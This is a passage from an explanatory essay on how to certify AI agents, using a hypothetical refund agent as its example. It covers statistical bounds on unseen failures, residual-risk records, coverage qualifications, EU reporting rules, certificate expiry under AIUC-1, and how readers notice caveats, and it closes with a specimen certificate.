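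Over a year, about 120,000 of the shop's 10 million conversations, or 1.2%, would show a type of failure that the test did not reveal. This estimate is rough, with a 95% interval of about 0.3% to 2.1% by a standard approximation, but it doesn't require guessing what the unseen types are or how many exist. Even if the supplier fixed all 20 known types perfectly and broke nothing else, the failure rate would fall only from 4% to about 1.2%.

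The researcher Marcel Böhme brought this method to software testing in 2018, treating faults and program behaviours as an ecologist treats species. He applied it to fuzzing, in which a tool feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs and checks for crashes. Even if no input causes a crash, the tool can count the parts of the program that only one input has reached, and use that count to estimate the chance that the next input will reach new code. Böhme argues that this is an upper limit on the chance that the next input will reveal a new fault, as long as inputs that reveal faults also reach new code.

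The method has problems when inputs aren't independent random draws. Many modern fuzzers keep any input that reaches new code and generate variations of it, so they become better at finding faults as they run. In 2021 Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz showed that the usual estimators then substantially understate the remaining risk. An engineer who relied on them might have to run the fuzzer orders of magnitude longer to reach the estimated level of risk. The researchers proposed new estimators that account for this, but designed them for fuzzers, not for people choosing refund conversations as test cases.

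A human tester can distort the estimate in a similar way. Suppose the tester repeats each of the 12 rare failures with a small variation, to confirm it, and adds the results to the record. Every type has now occurred at least twice, so the estimate falls from 1.2% to zero, though the tester has learned nothing about the unseen types. The estimate also depends on how reviewers sort the failures. If they record all 40 as "wrongful payment", there is only one type and the estimate is zero. The certifier should therefore define the failure types in advance and calculate the estimate from the random draws alone.

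The estimate has two further limits, even with a perfect random sample. It covers how often new types of failure will appear, not how much harm they will do. It is also zero if no conversation fails, as in the test of 300, even though the zero-failure bound still allows a failure rate of up to 1%. In that case, the certificate should state the bound.

### An upper bound or an admission of ignorance

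Several proposals from 2026 would make this kind of reporting compulsory for AI. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) sets out a record for deployment decisions in which residual risk must appear either as an upper bound or as an explicit abstention, meaning a statement that the evidence doesn't allow an estimate. Residual risk may never default to zero. Each claim is marked as supported within stated limits, refuted, unresolved or not applicable. A claim about a rate counts as supported only if the upper confidence limit is no higher than a threshold the evaluator set before the test.

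Srivastava illustrates this with an invented refund agent. Testers force it to attempt a refund above its limit 25 times, and none goes through. The upper confidence bound on the success rate is still 13.7%, so the claim that the rate is below the 10% threshold remains unresolved, though a summary might call the result a pass. The supplier then adds a payment check outside the model. None of 60 new attempts goes through, which lowers the bound to 6.0% and supports the claim. The claim that the agent *never* completes an unauthorised refund stays unresolved for lack of evidence from real use, so the shop may run only a pilot, on 5% of its customer requests for 30 days. The record lists an abstention on whether the refund policy itself harms customers even when the agent applies it correctly, because nobody has data on that risk.

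The certificate also has to specify how the evaluator calculated the limit. Srivastava notes that 29 clean trials are enough to rule out a 10% failure rate, which is right for a one-sided 95% bound. But the refund example uses two-sided intervals, which require 36 clean trials, so a supplier with 30 would pass only under the one-sided convention.

R-BED is a specification, and nobody has tested whether it leads to better decisions. Srivastava acknowledges this and adds that a record can meet every rule and still describe an unsafe system if the tests were poor.

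### Coverage qualifications for driving tests

A bound for the agent's overall use can hide categories with hardly any test cases. *Do Not Forget the Obvious RISC* (Hüger, 2026) proposes a simple remedy for testing self-driving cars. Evaluators name the high-risk conditions in advance, such as night or a pedestrian half hidden by a parked car, and direct their tests towards them. They then publish the results with a coverage qualification that lists the conditions the tests still didn't cover well enough.

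Hüger, who works at Volkswagen's software company CARIAD, tried this on 1,000 images from a car's front camera. An automatic tool tagged the images for six risky conditions. Hüger then chose 200 images in each of three ways: at random, by simple hand-written rules, and by a risk score. An image counted as a critical failure if it had a risk tag and a small pedestrian-detection model missed at least one person in it. Critical failures made up 34.0% of the random images, 35.0% of those chosen by the simple rules, and 98.5% of those chosen by risk score.

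The increase is less impressive than it looks. Only 366 of the 1,000 images had a non-zero risk score, so a random selection could be expected to reach at most about 37%. It reached 34%, which suggests that the detector missed at least one pedestrian in nearly every risky image, regardless of how Hüger selected it. The detector also missed 95.5% of the pedestrians in the random set, and a better one might give a quite different comparison. Hüger describes the study as a proof of concept and warns against reading its figures as estimates of robustness.

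The qualification itself is the more useful part. The pool contained only two night images and three with glare. The risk-based selection included both night images and none of those with glare. Hüger therefore reports the result along with the warning that it offers little evidence about either condition. However, the rule doesn't specify how many cases are enough. A certifier could fill that gap by calculating the zero-failure bound for each category. For the 300 refund conversations, drawn from traffic without photos, it might look like this:

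| Category | Conversations tested, none failed | Highest failure rate compatible with the result, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | 210 | 1.4% |
| Disputes, apart from chargebacks | 87 | 3.4% |
| Chargeback disputes | 3 | 63% |
| Conversations with photos | 0 | No limit |

Each limit applies individually, so the chance that at least one is wrong is higher than 5%. But the owner can quickly see that the test provides almost no evidence about chargebacks in particular.

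### What the EU asks developers to report

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, has a chapter on the most advanced models. Companies that sign it give the AI Office a report on each such model before release. The report covers the relevant evaluation results, how the company ran and scored the tests, and how it drew out the model's abilities. The company must also explain its uncertainty and assumptions about how people will use the model, justify why the risks are acceptable, and name the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold.

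The company must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if the AI Office asks. Reading these is a good way to catch a test that doesn't measure what its name suggests, or a grader that marks bad answers as good. Five samples are too few to check a failure rate, since they would contain no failure 77% of the time if the true rate were 5%. And because the company draws them from the tests it ran, they can't show which tests it left out. The regulator has to infer that from the stated assumptions.

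Model developers must update the report when something materially undermines their justification, such as access to new tools, and generally at least every six months for their most capable models. The shop that buys a refund agent built on a developer's model has no right to see the full report.

### When a certificate stops being valid

A certifier has to say when the result lapses, because the system can change unnoticed. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, points out that a new model version, an edited prompt or an updated document collection can change an assistant's behaviour with no visible change to the surrounding software. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and they want findings to carry explicit validity conditions and to lapse automatically when a key assumption fails.

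Voiding everything after every small edit would be expensive. Under R-BED, the evaluator instead declares which components each piece of evidence depends on, and how strongly. The consequences then follow from the size of the change:

| Size of the change | Component is critical to the evidence | Component is relevant to it | Component is peripheral to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | Someone checks that the evidence still holds | Nothing happens | Nothing happens |
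| Minor | The evaluator reruns the test | Someone checks that the evidence still holds | Nothing happens |
| Major | The evidence no longer counts | The evaluator reruns the test | Someone checks that the evidence still holds |

Srivastava offers these defaults as an illustration for organisations to adapt. They are hard to apply to a language model, because the size of an edit doesn't reliably predict its effect. Most software teams would class deleting the word "not" from the agent's instructions as a patch. In Srivastava's example, the instructions are classed only as "relevant" to the test of over-limit refunds, so a patch to them would have no effect on the evidence. A shop would do better to require a fresh random sample after every edit to the instructions. The scheme also doesn't yet deal with many small changes that add up to a large one.

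A change in the customers can void a certificate even if the software stays the same. An agent that fails only in disputes would fail twice as often overall if disputes rose from 30% to 60% of conversations. If disputes rose only to a third of conversations, the highest failure rate compatible with the clean test would be 1.1%, still close to the certified figure. The certifier could therefore make the certificate lapse when disputes exceed a third of a month's conversations, which the shop can check from its own logs.

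Some schemes combine an expiry date with regular retesting. One is AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that also insures them. According to the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), which lists certified firms in its public registry, certification involves quarterly attacks by testers and a yearly review of the firm's controls. *AIUC-1 Certification*, by Fin, a maker of customer-service agents, adds that the certificate is valid for 12 months but lapses if technical testing isn't done at least every three months. According to CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1*, firms must also run internal tests before deploying system changes that need formal review.

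Without those internal tests, a quarter would be a long gap between retests. If the supplier installed a worse model the day after a retest, and the agent then failed 5% of the time, it could make 125,000 wrongful payments before the next retest. But the supplier runs the internal tests itself. The quarterly attacks also look for faults and don't estimate how often the agent fails with ordinary customers.

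In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser warns that the vendor decides which agent, tools and uses the certificate covers. The certificate reflects only the annual audit, so buyers should ask for the results of the latest quarterly retest. Zeltser also notes that AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money on claims if they certified bad agents.

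### Do readers notice the caveats?

Even a precise list of exclusions is of little use if nobody reads it, and the way certifiers publish such lists makes them easy to miss. UL Solutions' *AI Management System Certification Service Terms* (2026) state that an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not guarantee that any specific AI system is safe, but this statement is in the contract with the certified firm, which the firm's customers are unlikely to read. Announcements tend to use broad language. Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, reports that AIUC and the American accountants' institute describe their new joint certification as the first "comprehensive" independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents.

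Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that customers may mistake limited findings for a broader endorsement. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and gives no data to support this opinion. The available data come from other fields and are mostly discouraging. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014) studied the browsing of 48,154 visitors to software companies' websites. Only one or two in every 1,000 retail shoppers opened the licence agreement, and most of those read only a small part. Business customers who commission a safety certificate are probably more careful. Even so, in focus groups run by Gray, Turner, Coram and Mock (2011), professional users of company accounts valued the auditor's report but tended not to read all of it.

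Short, structured information works better than small print. In 2009 Schwartz, Woloshin and Welch gave some people drug advertisements with the usual small print, and others the same advertisements with a one-page table of benefits and side effects. When asked to choose between two heartburn drugs, 68% of those with the table picked the better one, compared with 31% of the others. Stating uncertainty need not greatly reduce trust in the certifier. In five experiments with 5,780 people, van der Bles and colleagues (2020) found that stating the uncertainty around a figure reduced trust only slightly, and mostly when it was expressed in words rather than as a numerical range.

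These results support putting the main exclusions and a numerical bound on the first page. Audit headings can also have consequences even if nobody reads the details. The US securities regulator, for example, generally doesn't accept a listed company's annual accounts if the auditor has qualified the opinion because of missing evidence. A shop's insurer or payment provider could attach similar consequences to the heading of an AI certificate.

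### A specimen certificate for the refund agent

A certificate along these lines could fit in one paragraph:

> This certificate is valid until August 31 and is qualified because we did not test conversations with photos, which make up 4% of the total. We conclude with 95% confidence that version 4.2 of the refund agent pays refunds that violate the shop's policy in fewer than 1% of text conversations like those of March to May. This could still mean about 95,000 wrongful payments a year. We drew 300 conversations at random from the shop's complete log of text conversations for those months, after the supplier had committed to this version, and found no wrongful payments when we tested the agent on them. The supplier paid for the test but did not choose or see the cases. Nobody has run another test of this kind on this version. Only three of the conversations were chargeback disputes, too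 few to support a separate claim about them. We did not test organised fraud. Our conclusion assumes that the agent behaves with customers as it did in our tests, and that our reviewers recognised every wrongful payment. The certificate lapses early if anyone changes the model, its instructions, the payment tool or the refund policy, or if chargeback disputes exceed a third of any month's conversations.
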